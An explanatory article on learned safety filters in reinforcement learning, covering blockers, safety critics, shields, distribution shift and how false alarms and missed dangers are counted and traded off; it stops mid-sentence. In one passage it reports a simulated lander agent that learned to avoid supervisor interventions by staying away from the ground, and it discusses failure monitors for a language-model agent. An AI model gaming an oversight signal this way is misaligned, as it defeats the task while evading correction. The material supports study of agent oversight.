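# Learned safety filters in reinforcement learning: distribution shift and the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers

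## What a learned safety filter is and what it learns from

A learned safety filter is a program that checks each action a reinforcement-learning agent chooses before the action takes effect in the environment. If the filter predicts harm, it blocks the action or substitutes another. Engineers train such filters on examples because, in most settings of interest, nobody can specify in advance which actions are dangerous in which situations. A trained filter can block a safe action (a false positive) or pass a dangerous one (a false negative), and the rates of both errors change when the filter encounters situations unlike those in its training data.

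Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, following transition rules that may involve chance, and returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

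In a toy example, an agent moves through a five-by-five grid with one lava cell in the middle. It starts in the bottom left corner, can move up, down, left or right, and earns a reward for reaching the top right corner. Entering the lava is the catastrophe, an outcome that the designers have ruled out in advance. The other 24 cells have four moves each, which gives 96 pairs of state and action, and four of those pairs lead straight into the lava.

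An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns that lava is dangerous by walking into it. Designers can attach a large penalty to the lava, but the agent has to incur the penalty before it can learn from it, and it may later forget what it learned. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) heavily penalized agents in three Atari games for events defined as catastrophes, but did not block those events. The agents never stopped causing catastrophes completely. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. The agent had to repeat the catastrophe occasionally to relearn how bad it was.

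Constrained training is a more formal version of the same idea. The designer caps the expected total harm, and the training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward under that cap. Because the cap applies only to the average, an agent that enters lava in one episode out of a hundred satisfies a cap of 0.01 lava entries per episode. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to constrained methods on this ground in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, since these methods generally permit failures in individual runs. Designers who instead subtract harm from the reward as a weighted penalty have to tune the weight. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAITH* that a small weight can let violations through and a large one can make the policy too cautious. Neither approach blocks a bad action at the moment the agent picks it.

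The agent's own policy, here called the task policy, proposes an action, and the filter outputs the action that the environment receives. To the agent, the filter and the environment together act as one altered environment, in which a push towards the lava has a different result. Oh and colleagues proved that if the filter always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged, an agent that learns the best policy in the altered environment gets as much long-run reward as the best safe policy. These two conditions amount to no false negatives and no false positives, which a learned filter can only approximate.

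### How the filters work

The simplest learned filter is a blocker, a classifier trained on labelled pairs of state and action. Saunders and colleagues first had a person watch the agent play a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours, block every catastrophic action and substitute a safe one. The system recorded each state, each proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. The researchers then trained a neural network to reproduce the blocking decisions. The network scores each action, and the blocker stops any action whose score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to avoid missing any catastrophe, accepting extra false alarms. Finally, the blocker replaced the person for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

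A blocker has only as much foresight as its labels. Saunders and colleagues confined themselves to catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, such as a paddle drifting into a forbidden strip of the screen. Many dangers have to be headed off earlier, and for these a safety critic is the more natural tool. This is a learned function that estimates the chance or cost of future harm after taking a given action in a given state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, start from the observation that it is easy to tell that a robot has fallen and hard to specify the conditions that lead up to a fall. Their critic needs only the first kind of information. It learns from the equation

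Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × average of Q(s′, a′)

where I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Each estimate borrows from the estimate one step later, so news of a failure travels backwards through the states that led to it. At run time the filter scores a batch of candidate actions and discards those above the threshold. In a navigation task with two lava pits and a narrow bridge between them, a threshold of 0.05 sent the agent the long way round, and a threshold of 0.2 let it cross the bridge.

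Critics differ in what they estimate. Zhang and colleagues use one that predicts the worst harm along the best future still available to the agent, and they call this a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a critic deliberately trained to overestimate the probability of failure, which should reduce missed dangers but increase false alarms.

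The remaining approach is to look ahead with a shield, a safety filter that consults a model of the environment, which may itself be learned. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), the shield samples several imagined futures for a proposed action and interferes if the share that ends in a violation exceeds a fixed limit. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) developed this further for Atari games, with a system that learns to predict how the game will continue. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield simulates 512 continuations of 15 steps each, with the task policy choosing all the later actions, and safety critics extend the lookahead to 30 steps. The shield allows the action if at least 99 per cent of the continuations are free of violations, so six with violations are enough to block it. In KungFuMaster,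 the shield cut violations during training from 427,476 to 10,936. In Enduro the drop was far smaller, from 167,933 to 132,147. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Goodall and Belardinelli bound the error in such a count. Their settings use 512 imagined futures and allow the estimated probability of safety to be off by 0.09. If the futures came from the true dynamics, the chance of a larger error would be at most about 1 in 2,000. With a learned model, that limit rises to about 1 in 4. It also holds only if, for a look-ahead of 30 steps, the model's one-step predictions in every state differ from reality by no more than 0.003 in total variation (the largest gap in the probability of any event). Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption strong, and suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant states may be enough.

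A learned model can also generate simulated roll-outs for training. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter's own policy learns from these roll-outs. It receives a reward for staying in states that are both safe and well covered by the model, and a penalty for leaving them.

Unlike learned filters, shields computed from a known model can give guarantees. An engineer first writes down the states, the possible transitions and the forbidden outcomes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that then calculates, for each action in each state, the probability of eventual harm if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action if that probability is no higher than a set threshold. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that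 methods requiring proof of safety may reject a safe action but never accept an unsafe one.

All of this depends on the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield gives no protection against reaching it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues proved that when the requirement is simply never to enter a bad state, a shield that tolerates no risk stays valid if the model includes every transition that can happen in reality, even if its probabilities and rewards are wrong. In the lava grid, the guarantee still holds if the designer overestimates how often the agent slips, but it is lost if the designer leaves slipping out of the model.

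### What replaces a blocked action

If the task policy ranks its options, the filter can replace a rejected action with the next-best one that passes. In the lava grid, if an agent just left of the lava ranks "right" first and "up" second, the filter rejects "right" and the agent goes up. Some shields achieve the same result by giving the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses.

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor torques, the filter can look for the nearest safe action. Zhang and colleagues train a network to make the smallest correction that satisfies the safety critic, so the robot doesn't have to search for it at every step. This approach needs a meaningful distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that discrete actions may not have one. For example, "up" is no closer to "left" than "down" is.

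The filter can instead hand control to a fallback controller until the danger passes. This controller may simply brake or land. Goodall and Belardinelli had no such controller for Atari games, so they trained a separate policy to minimise predicted harm and ignore the reward. Because every part of their system is learned from scratch, they concede that there are few guarantees early in training. The agent can still come to harm after a correct alarm if the fallback chooses a bad action.

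Krasowski and colleagues compared several of these options on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, using filters with a known model. On average over five learning algorithms, replacing the blocked action outright did better than moving it to the nearest safe one. This result may not carry over to other control problems.

A state is recoverable if some available controller can still avoid harm from it. Once the agent leaves the recoverable states, no safe action exists, so the search for the nearest one fails. In that case, Srinivasan and colleagues use the action with the lowest predicted chance of failure, while the filter in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* picks an action at random. Zhang and colleagues designed their filter for this case and tested it on a humanoid robot that receives a hard push while standing near a person. The robot gives up its balance and falls away from the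 person.

### Where the training examples come from

Every training example has an input, usually a state-action pair, and a label that marks the input as safe or unsafe or rates its risk.

The filter learns from the situations the agent encounters, which depend on where episodes start, how the environment responds to actions, and which actions the task policy prefers. Suppose the agent in the lava grid has already learned to go up the left edge and along the top. It never comes within reach of the lava, so a filter trained on its behaviour receives no example of the four unsafe moves. A less skilled agent would provide more useful examples. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) compares a blocker trained on data from an agent that plans with a model with one trained on data from an agent without a model. Both had between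 500 and 2,000 steps of human supervision in the same island navigation task. The blocker trained on the planning agent's data agreed with the human more often, with accuracy about 20 per cent higher on average.

Researchers try to widen the range of data the filter learns from. During a training phase in which failures do no damage, Srinivasan and colleagues steer their agent towards actions just below the risk threshold, where the critic has most to learn. Zhang and colleagues keep a large store of past unsafe and near-unsafe transitions and mix in random actions. Coverage matters to the theory too, because the safety proof by Srinivasan and colleagues assumes that the training data include every state and action the agent will meet later. They name queries outside those data as a problem for future work.

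The filter also changes its own inputs, because overriding actions leads the agent to states it would not otherwise have reached. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a robot policy trained on demonstrations can, under a filter, visit states that differ from those in the demonstrations, so it faces situations it was not trained to handle. A filter trained on records of an unfiltered agent can likewise encounter states missing from its training data.

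Labels depend on the dynamics, on what the designers count as harm, and on who controls the agent after the action. Suppose the agent is two cells to the left of the lava and moves right. It is now beside the lava, unharmed. If a careful controller takes over, the risk of that move is zero. If the next action comes from a policy that moves right with probability 0.5 and otherwise never enters the lava, the equation above with γ at 0.9 gives a risk of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.41. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would allow the move in the first case and block it in the second.

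Published filters differ in what they assume the agent does after the action being judged. Pranger and Könighofer, like Zhang and colleagues, assume it then behaves as safely as possible. Goodall and Belardinelli assume the task policy continues. Srinivasan and colleagues assume the task policy continues with the filter switched on, because they found that without the filter, even cautious actions look dangerous if the training data include an early, untrained agent, whose reckless actions tend to follow them. Which assumption is right depends on how one defines an unsafe action.

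### What can change after training

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations or labels in the filter's training data and those that occur in use. Statisticians distinguish three forms. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Under label shift, the share of proposed actions that are unsafe (the base rate) changes, but safe and unsafe actions each look the same as before. Under concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes. In reinforcement learning, five obvious things can change, and they don't map neatly onto these forms.

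| What changes | Example in the lava grid | Main form of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The lava moves one cell to the right | Concept shift if the filter receives only coordinates; covariate shift if it receives a picture of the grid |
| Dynamics | The floor becomes slippery | Concept shift, along with new inputs |
| Reward | A new prize lies next to the lava | Covariate shift, usually with a new base rate |
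| Agent | A more reckless learner takes over | Covariate shift, usually with a new base rate |
| Definition of harm | Standing beside the lava now counts as harm | Concept shift |

The answer in the layout row depends on what input the designers give the filter. Suppose the input is just the agent's row and column plus the proposed move. After the lava shifts one cell to the right, the filter still blocks three moves that are now harmless (the fourth started from the cell that has become lava) and allows all four that are now fatal. More data from the old grid would not help, because some of its labels are wrong for the new one. If the input is a picture of the whole grid, the rule "do not step onto the lava" remains correct for every layout. A filter trained on many layouts could learn this rule, but training on a single layout doesn't require it to. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q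 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains agents in one gridworld and tests them in another, treats freeing even a single cell as a major shift.

When the dynamics change, the effect on which moves count as unsafe depends on the threshold. Suppose one move in ten now slips sideways, with an equal chance of going to either side. Each of the eight moves along the edge of the lava then carries a 5 per cent risk of falling in. A filter that should block anything above 3 per cent now has twelve unsafe moves to catch instead of four. With a 10 per cent limit, the unsafe moves are the same as before, at least counting only the next step.

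Changing the reward or the agent does not move the lava or alter the immediate danger of each move, but it does change how often the agent proposes dangerous moves. This would be pure label shift only if the new agent proposed the same four fatal moves more often but in the same proportions, with its safe moves distributed as before. That is unlikely, since an agent drawn to the lava also spends its time in different cells. The labels also stay the same only if they do not depend on the task policy. If a critic estimates the danger of an action by assuming that the old agent will act afterwards, its estimates no longer apply once the agent is replaced, so for that critic a change of agent is also a concept shift.

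The blocker's inputs can shift even when nobody alters the grid or swaps the agent. Saunders and colleagues point out that these inputs drift as the task policy learns, and they suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of labelling. The direction of the drift depends partly on whether the agent is penalised for a blocked proposal. Saunders and colleagues penalise it, which gives it a reason to stop proposing catastrophic actions. Oh and colleagues report from earlier work on control systems that, without a penalty, a task policy that takes no account of the filter may keep attempting the same unsafe action and triggering the same override.

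## How false positives and false negatives are defined and counted

Counting a filter's errors requires a definition of an unsafe action. For example, suppose a car is heading for a wall at 4 metres per second, and its brakes slow it at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, which is 16 ÷ 4 = 4 metres. The task policy proposes to hold the speed for another tenth of a second, during which the car would travel 0.4 metres.

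When the wall is 3 metres away, the car won't crash in the next tenth of a second, but a crash is already certain, because even if the car brakes at once it will hit the wall at 2 metres per second. A filter that allows the proposed action makes no error if "unsafe" means harm on the next step, but the decision is a false negative if "unsafe" means harm that no later action can prevent.

### What counts as an unsafe action

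Under a next-step definition, an action is unsafe if harm follows immediately. Under a task-policy definition, it is unsafe if harm follows at any later point while the task policy stays in control. Under a best-controller definition, it is unsafe only if harm follows no matter which available controller takes over.

Zhang and colleagues give the mathematics for systems without chance. Let h(s) be a number that is positive when state s is harmful, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states after the action. If policy π makes all the later choices, the peak harm is

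V(π) = max(h(s₁), h(s₂), …)

and the best achievable result is V\*, the smallest V(π) over all policies. An action is unsafe under the task-policy definition if V(π) is above zero, and under the best-controller definition if V\* is. V\* can never exceed V(π). It also can't fall below h(s₁), because no later choice affects the first state. So every action that does harm on the next step is also unsafe under the best-controller definition, and every action that is unsafe under the best-controller definition is also unsafe under the task-policy one.

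The table applies the definitions to the proposal to hold the speed, assuming a careless task policy that starts braking only 2 metres from the wall.

| Distance to wall | Next step | Task policy continues | Best controller, brakes at 2 m/s² | Best controller, brakes at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| 5 m | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 3 m | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

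A filter that blocks the car at 20 metres is correct under the task-policy definition but raises a false alarm under the best-controller definition. The 5-metre row shows the effect of brake wear. When the worn brakes slow the car at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 8 metres to stop, so a filter that allows it to continue at 5 metres, which was correct before, now makes a false negative. If the filter receives only distance and speed, its input is the same before and after the wear.

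At 3 metres, even braking is "unsafe" under the best-controller definition, so blocking an action can't help. The car could still stop at 4.2 metres, but it held its speed for a tenth of a second, which left it 3.8 metres, too short a distance to stop in. This is a reason to count misses only for actions that start from recoverable states, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) does.

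In practice, "the best available controller" often means the one the designers have. For the car on a straight line, this makes no difference, because no controller can do better than maximum braking. A car that can also swerve might escape from 3 metres, in which case a label based on braking alone would be too strict. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give an example from a simulated race track in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. They numerically computed the largest set of states from which at least one controller could keep the vehicle within its limits, and compared several filters with it. One filter had learned which states were safe for a particular backup controller that follows the centre of the track. It never classified an unsafe state as safe, but its false-positive rate (which they call the false-unsafe rate) was 36.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute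 this caution to the filter's reliance on the backup controller. At least some of these false positives would be correct decisions if "safe" meant safe under the centreline controller.

The opposite problem arises when the best possible controller is not available in practice. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) picked 250 starting states from which an exact controller could steer a simulated vehicle clear of an obstacle. Their learned fallback controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of them. If an action leaves the vehicle in one of the other ten states, a collision is avoidable in principle but still happens if the filter hands control to that fallback.

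Next-step labels are the easiest to collect, but they identify danger late. In one simulation, a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, a classifier that recognises fallen blocks raised the alarm at step 28, while a detector trained to predict unavoidable failure raised it at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. Saunders and colleagues describe a longer delay in Pong, where the mistake that loses a point can come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. They defined a catastrophic action as one the human overseer found unacceptable under any circumstances, so a blocker that matches its labels perfectly can still repeat the overseer's mistakes.

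### The confusion matrix and the ROC curve

Once each proposed action has a label, there are four possible outcomes, which statisticians arrange in a confusion matrix.

| | Action was unsafe | Action was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks it | True positive | False positive |
| Filter passes it | False negative | True negative |

Recall is the share of unsafe actions that the filter blocks, and the false-negative rate, or miss rate, is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of safe actions that the filter blocks. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were unsafe. Accuracy is the share of all the filter's decisions that were correct.

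Nakamura and colleagues compared a filter that works from camera images with an exact numerical solution for a simulated vehicle. They classified states instead of actions, but the arithmetic is the same. Out of every 1,000 states, the filter correctly flagged 217 as unsafe, missed 3, wrongly flagged 21 and correctly accepted 759. That gives a recall of 217/220, or 98.6 per cent, a false-positive rate of 21/780, or 2.7 per cent, and a precision of 217/238, or 91 per cent.

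They report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.984, with "safe" as the positive class. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the same counts give 0.948. A second filter, which received the vehicle's true position, scored almost the same as the image-based filter with either choice of positive class. These similar scores conceal a large difference for a safety filter, because the second filter missed 5 per cent of the unsafe states while the image-based filter missed 1.4 per cent. The second filter made up the difference in F1 by raising fewer false alarms.

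Precision also requires a definition of a true positive. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a benchmark in which learned programs defend a simulated computer network. It reports that an earlier paper gave a formula for precision without defining a true positive. The audit counts wiping and restoring a machine as a true positive if an intruder was active on it one step before the restoration finished. Because restoring takes time, a restoration can count as a true positive even if the intrusion began after the defender decided to restore the machine.

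Most learned filters produce a risk score, so their error rates depend on the threshold for blocking. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the filter blocks nothing, to the top right, where it blocks everything and both rates are 100 per cent. Random blocking traces the diagonal between these corners, while a good filter's curve bends towards the top left.

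Mootz and colleagues report enough points to sketch such a curve for individual actions. In their simulation, a ball rolls through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. Each action consists of five pushes, and it is labeled a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. One filter judges actions from the image representation that the ball's planner uses. Another uses its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels. The researchers set each filter's threshold to let through a chosen share of hazards, then measured how many safe actions the filter refused.

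| Target miss rate | Safe actions refused, planner's representation | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The separate encoder is far better when misses must be rare, but it has no advantage when missing one danger in five is acceptable. Comparing two filters at a single threshold could therefore support either conclusion, depending on the threshold.

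The weaker filter fails because the planner's representation leaves out the block. To test this, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and action, but with the block placed to make the action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's representation classified both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. It therefore made exactly one error per pair, and changing the threshold could not have reduced the errors. The filter with the separate encoder told the two scenes apart in 86 per cent of the pairs.

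They also derive a lower limit on false alarms by grouping the logged actions into cells with similar representations and similar actions. A filter that gives one verdict per cell can avoid missing any logged hazard only by refusing every cell that contains one, including the safe actions there. The share of all safe actions that fall in these cells is therefore the lowest false-positive rate such a filter can achieve. It was 96 or 97 per cent for the planner's representation and 44 to 46 per cent for the separate encoder. These figures depend on the size of the cells, and the trained filters do better because they can distinguish actions within a cell.

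An overall miss rate can also hide a much higher miss rate for one kind of hazard. At the 2 per cent setting, the filter on the planner's representation missed 1.8 per cent of all hazards but 15.3 per cent of those that the block caused. The overall rate is low because most hazards are wall collisions, and the walls never move, so the ball's position and speed are enough to predict most of these collisions.

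### Why most alarms can be false when dangers are rare

Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one column of the confusion matrix, so they don't depend on how often the agent proposes unsafe actions. Precision does. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate p,

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a filter has a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. If one proposal in 166 is unsafe, then 166 proposals produce on average 0.99 justified blocks and 1.65 unjustified ones, so the filter's precision, the share of blocks that are justified, is about 37.5 per cent. If one proposal in 100,000 is unsafe, then 100,000 proposals produce on average 0.99 justified blocks and about 1,000 unjustified ones. Precision falls to about 0.1 per cent, even though the filter is equally good at telling safe proposals from unsafe ones in both cases. Both base rates come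 from the Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues, the first from early in training and the second from after the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) was an early attempt to measure a blocker's errors against the amount of human labelling. It tested its two blockers, one trained on the planning agent's data and the other on the model-free agent's, on held-out examples from the island task, where the catastrophe is falling into water. A decision counted as correct if it matched the human's.

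| Human-supervised steps | Planning agent: accuracy, precision, recall | Model-free agent: accuracy, precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78%, 69.4%, 100% | 57%, 53%, 98% |
| 750 | 85%, 80%, 92% | 55%, 52%, 100% |
| 1,000 | 89%, 81%, 100% | 78%, 70%, 96% |
| 2,000 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86%, 78%, 100% |

The paper reports higher average recall for the blocker trained on the planning agent's data, but its table gives 98.0 per cent for that blocker and 98.5 for the model-free agent's. The planning agent's blocker did raise fewer false alarms. At 750 steps, the model-free agent's blocker caught every unsafe action in the test but also blocked about nine in ten of the safe ones.

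That last figure follows from the table, which is consistent only with test sets in which about half the actions were unsafe. On such a set, a blocker can have high precision even if it often blocks safe actions. After 1,000 steps, the blocker trained on the planning agent's data had a precision of 81 per cent and, by the same reasoning, a false-positive rate of about 22 per cent. With one unsafe proposal in 166, the same false-positive rate would give a precision of roughly 3 per cent, even with perfect recall.

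This blocker had a measured recall of 100 per cent, yet the agent it supervised still caused 22 catastrophes during training, against 100 without a blocker. The paper does not establish why. The agent may have reached situations that the test set did not cover, or the test set may have been too small to reveal a low miss rate. A filter that catches all 100 unsafe examples in a test could still have a true miss rate of 3 per cent, since a filter with that rate would pass about one time in twenty. Larger samples are hard to collect when danger is rare. If one proposal in 100,000 is unsafe, an evaluator has to check about ten million to find 100 unsafe ones.

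### From single actions to whole episodes

Small error rates add up over an episode. If an agent makes 100 unsafe proposals and the filter misses each with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Likewise, if the filter blocks each of 100 safe proposals with probability 0.01, again independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63 per cent.

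But independence is a poor assumption, because most trained filters are deterministic and give the same verdict every time they see the same action in the same state. Suppose an agent proposes the same unsafe action 100 times in one state, and the filter fails in 1 per cent of such states. The chance of any miss is then only 1 per cent, but a failure produces 100 misses. The expected number of misses is still one, as it is under independence, so an evaluator who knows only the average miss rate can't tell frequent single misses from a rare long run of them.

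A repeated false positive can keep the agent from ever finishing its task. Suppose a maze has a single corridor to the goal and the filter wrongly blocks the step into it. The filter blocks the agent each time it tries that step, and the agent may keep trying until time runs out. The agent then fails the task 100 per cent of the time, even though the false-positive rate over the whole maze may be well under 1 per cent.

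The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues fits this pattern. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, and the other attempts ended in a collision. With the filter on the planner's own representation, it reached 39 per cent, and the other 61 per cent of attempts stalled, meaning that the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything within 60 actions. On logged random actions, this filter refused about 30 per cent of the safe ones. If each refusal were independent, with that probability, a planner that kept proposing safe actions would be refused five times in a row about once in 400 tries and would rarely be stuck for long. The filter may refuse the planner's proposals more often than random actions, but independent errors would be unlikely to produce so many stalls. With the filter that used a separate encoder, 22 per cent of attempts stalled, and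 the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter.

### Outcomes that blocking hides

All these rates require the true label of every proposed action, but a working filter removes much of the evidence for those labels, because an observer can see an action's outcome only if the filter lets it through.

Suppose a filter passes 9,900 actions in a day, two of which cause immediate harm, and blocks 100. The log would be the same whether all the blocks were justified or none were. If all were, recall was 100/102, or 98 per cent, and there were no false positives. If none were, recall was zero and all 100 blocks were false positives.

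Actions that the filter passes can also be hard to label. Under the best-controller definition, a crash means that the agent took at least one unsafe action or started in a state where no controller could have prevented a crash, but it does not show which action was unsafe. If the agent finishes unharmed in a deterministic environment, every action it took was safe by that definition.

An emergency stop leaves even more unobserved than replacing a single action does. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that learn from a supervisor who can only halt them. A stop ends the episode, so when it is mistaken, researchers also can't observe any of the states that would have followed.

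In simulation, researchers can find out what a blocked action would have led to by copying the simulator's state, executing the action in the copy, and then handing over to a chosen controller. Mootz and colleagues label their logged actions with the same kind of test, running the five pushes and then up to ten braking actions. They checked 2,500 of these runs and found that the ball had always come to rest with no later contact, so ten braking actions were enough. They trained all their filters on an earlier version of the label that ignored contact during the pushes, then evaluated them on the corrected version.

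Nobody can rewind a real machine, so labellers must work from hindsight. They run the agent without a filter in a setting where failures do little harm, or let a few doubtful actions through, and label the recording once they know how it ended. Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 recordings of a robot arm handling an open bag of sweets, including 150 demonstrations of deliberate spilling, and marked the visible spills by hand. Hindsight labels tend to follow the task-policy definition, because they record what happened under the controller in charge, not whether a better one could have prevented the failure. Labellers also make mistakes. After one blocker for the game Road Runner failed, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among its 20,000 training frames, and the retrained blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

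In small systems, a reference solver avoids the problem by computing the correct label for every state or action, including those the filter would block. Pranger and Könighofer's shielding tool can do this for gridworlds, and Wang and colleagues used a solver in their race-track comparison for a vehicle described by five numbers. They had no such ground truth for a more realistic racing car described by seven numbers, so they could not report its error rates. Instead, they estimated how much of the drivable region each learned filter and its fallback could keep safe, allowing up to 1 per cent of the region counted as safe to be unsafe. The estimates ranged from 21 to 51 per cent. They can be used to compare how cautious the filters are, but the size of the true safe region is unknown.

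### What collision, timeout and intervention rates leave out

Because labels are hard to get, many papers report events they can count directly, such as collisions, timeouts and interventions. Oh and colleagues, for example, plot cumulative safety violations. They recorded none with a filter that simulates the future before each action, and some with a faster filter that relies on a learned estimate. These counts are good evidence of which filter protects better in their two tasks, but they don't give either filter's miss rate.

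A collision rate depends on the agent as much as on the filter. If one in 166 of an agent's proposed actions is unsafe and its filter has 99 per cent recall, one unsafe action gets through per 16,600 proposals on average. If another agent proposes one unsafe action in 100,000 and its filter misses half of them, one gets through per 200,000. The second system looks about twelve times safer by this measure, even though its filter is far worse at catching unsafe actions. Collisions also include cases where the filter was right to block an action but the fallback controller failed. Timeouts can result from false positives, but also from justified blocks after which the agent found no other route, or from the agent's inability to do the task.

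The intervention rate counts justified and unjustified blocks together. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning (2026)* defines it in a typical way, as the share of steps on which the filter changes the action by more than a small amount. For the filter with 0.99 recall and a 0.01 false-positive rate, the intervention rate falls only from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent as the base rate drops from one in 166 to one in 100,000, while the share of blocks that are justified falls from 37.5 to 0.1 per cent. A low intervention rate also does not show that the agent performs well. Pronovost and colleagues describe a simulated lander whose supervisor intervenes when the lander descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground.

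Error rates do not reliably predict collisions. In the race-track comparison, Wang and colleagues ran each filter in 100 trials. A filter with a false-negative rate of 2.35 per cent crashed in 27 trials, while one with a rate of 8.52 per cent crashed in 14. They suspect that the first filter's crashes came from approximations in the step that corrects the action, which the error rate does not measure. The filter with the 36.8 per cent false-positive rate never crashed and got further round the track than any other. They suggest that it was accurate in the states that mattered for racing and over-cautious elsewhere. The error rates cover all the vehicle's possible states, but a racing car visits only a small part of them.

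## What each error costs and where to set the blocking threshold

Which threshold to choose depends on what each kind of error costs.

### What designers pay for each error

A false negative allows the harm the filter was meant to prevent. A false positive can reduce reward, halt the agent, cause harm through the replacement action, take up a person's time, or deprive the agent of experience it needs to learn.

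In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show how a shield can reduce reward. They tested a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk on a reward-seeking agent in a small slippery grid with a pit. Without the shield, the agent ended up in the pit 12.5 per cent of the time. A designer who accepts a 20 per cent risk would have no reason to stop this agent, yet the shield allowed only 2 per cent of its actions. Filters don't always reduce reward this much. In two simulated tasks, Oh and colleagues found that agents training behind a valid filter ended up with at least as much reward as agents using two standard methods without a filter.

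If the fallback is to brake, repeated false alarms leave the agent standing still. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, 109 attempts had a reachable goal. Over those attempts, the filter on the planner's own representation caused about 42 more stalls than the filter with a separate encoder, but allowed five to seven fewer collisions. So the more cautious filter is better overall if a collision does more harm than about nine stalled attempts, and worse if it does less harm than about six.

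A false positive can also be dangerous. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second with another car following 20 metres behind at the same speed. The filter misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle and brakes hard. The driver behind takes one second to react and covers 30 metres in that time, so the second car hits the first even if both brake equally hard.

Alarms that a person has to review take up time. The overseers in the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues needed about 0.8 seconds per observation. At that speed, a filter that raises 1,000 false alarms for every real one, as in the rare-danger example above, takes a reviewer about 13 minutes per real danger. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a failure monitor on recordings of a language-model agent that repairs software. With a strict threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3 per cent of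 failures. With a looser one, it caught 85.2 per cent, and 86.4 per cent of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the strict threshold if an alarm resets the agent automatically, and the looser one if the alarm only alerts an operator.

During training, a false alarm can deprive an agent of experience. Pronovost and colleagues added random errors to a simulated supervisor that can only end an episode. Without these errors, agents trained by their method succeeded 99 per cent of the time. When the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the steps at which it should have stopped the episode, agents still succeeded 95 per cent of the time, because they learned enough from the occasional correct stop. When false alarms were frequent enough to interrupt 99 per cent of episodes of normal length, success fell to 61 per cent, because the agents rarely reached the later part of the task. The two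 error rates are not directly comparable, since the first is per step and the second is per episode. Missed stops did no damage in this simulation, but on a real robot each one could cause an accident.

### When blocking is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is unsafe. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a safe action and C_FN the cost of passing an unsafe one, each measured as the extra cost compared with the right decision. Passing the action has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is cheaper when

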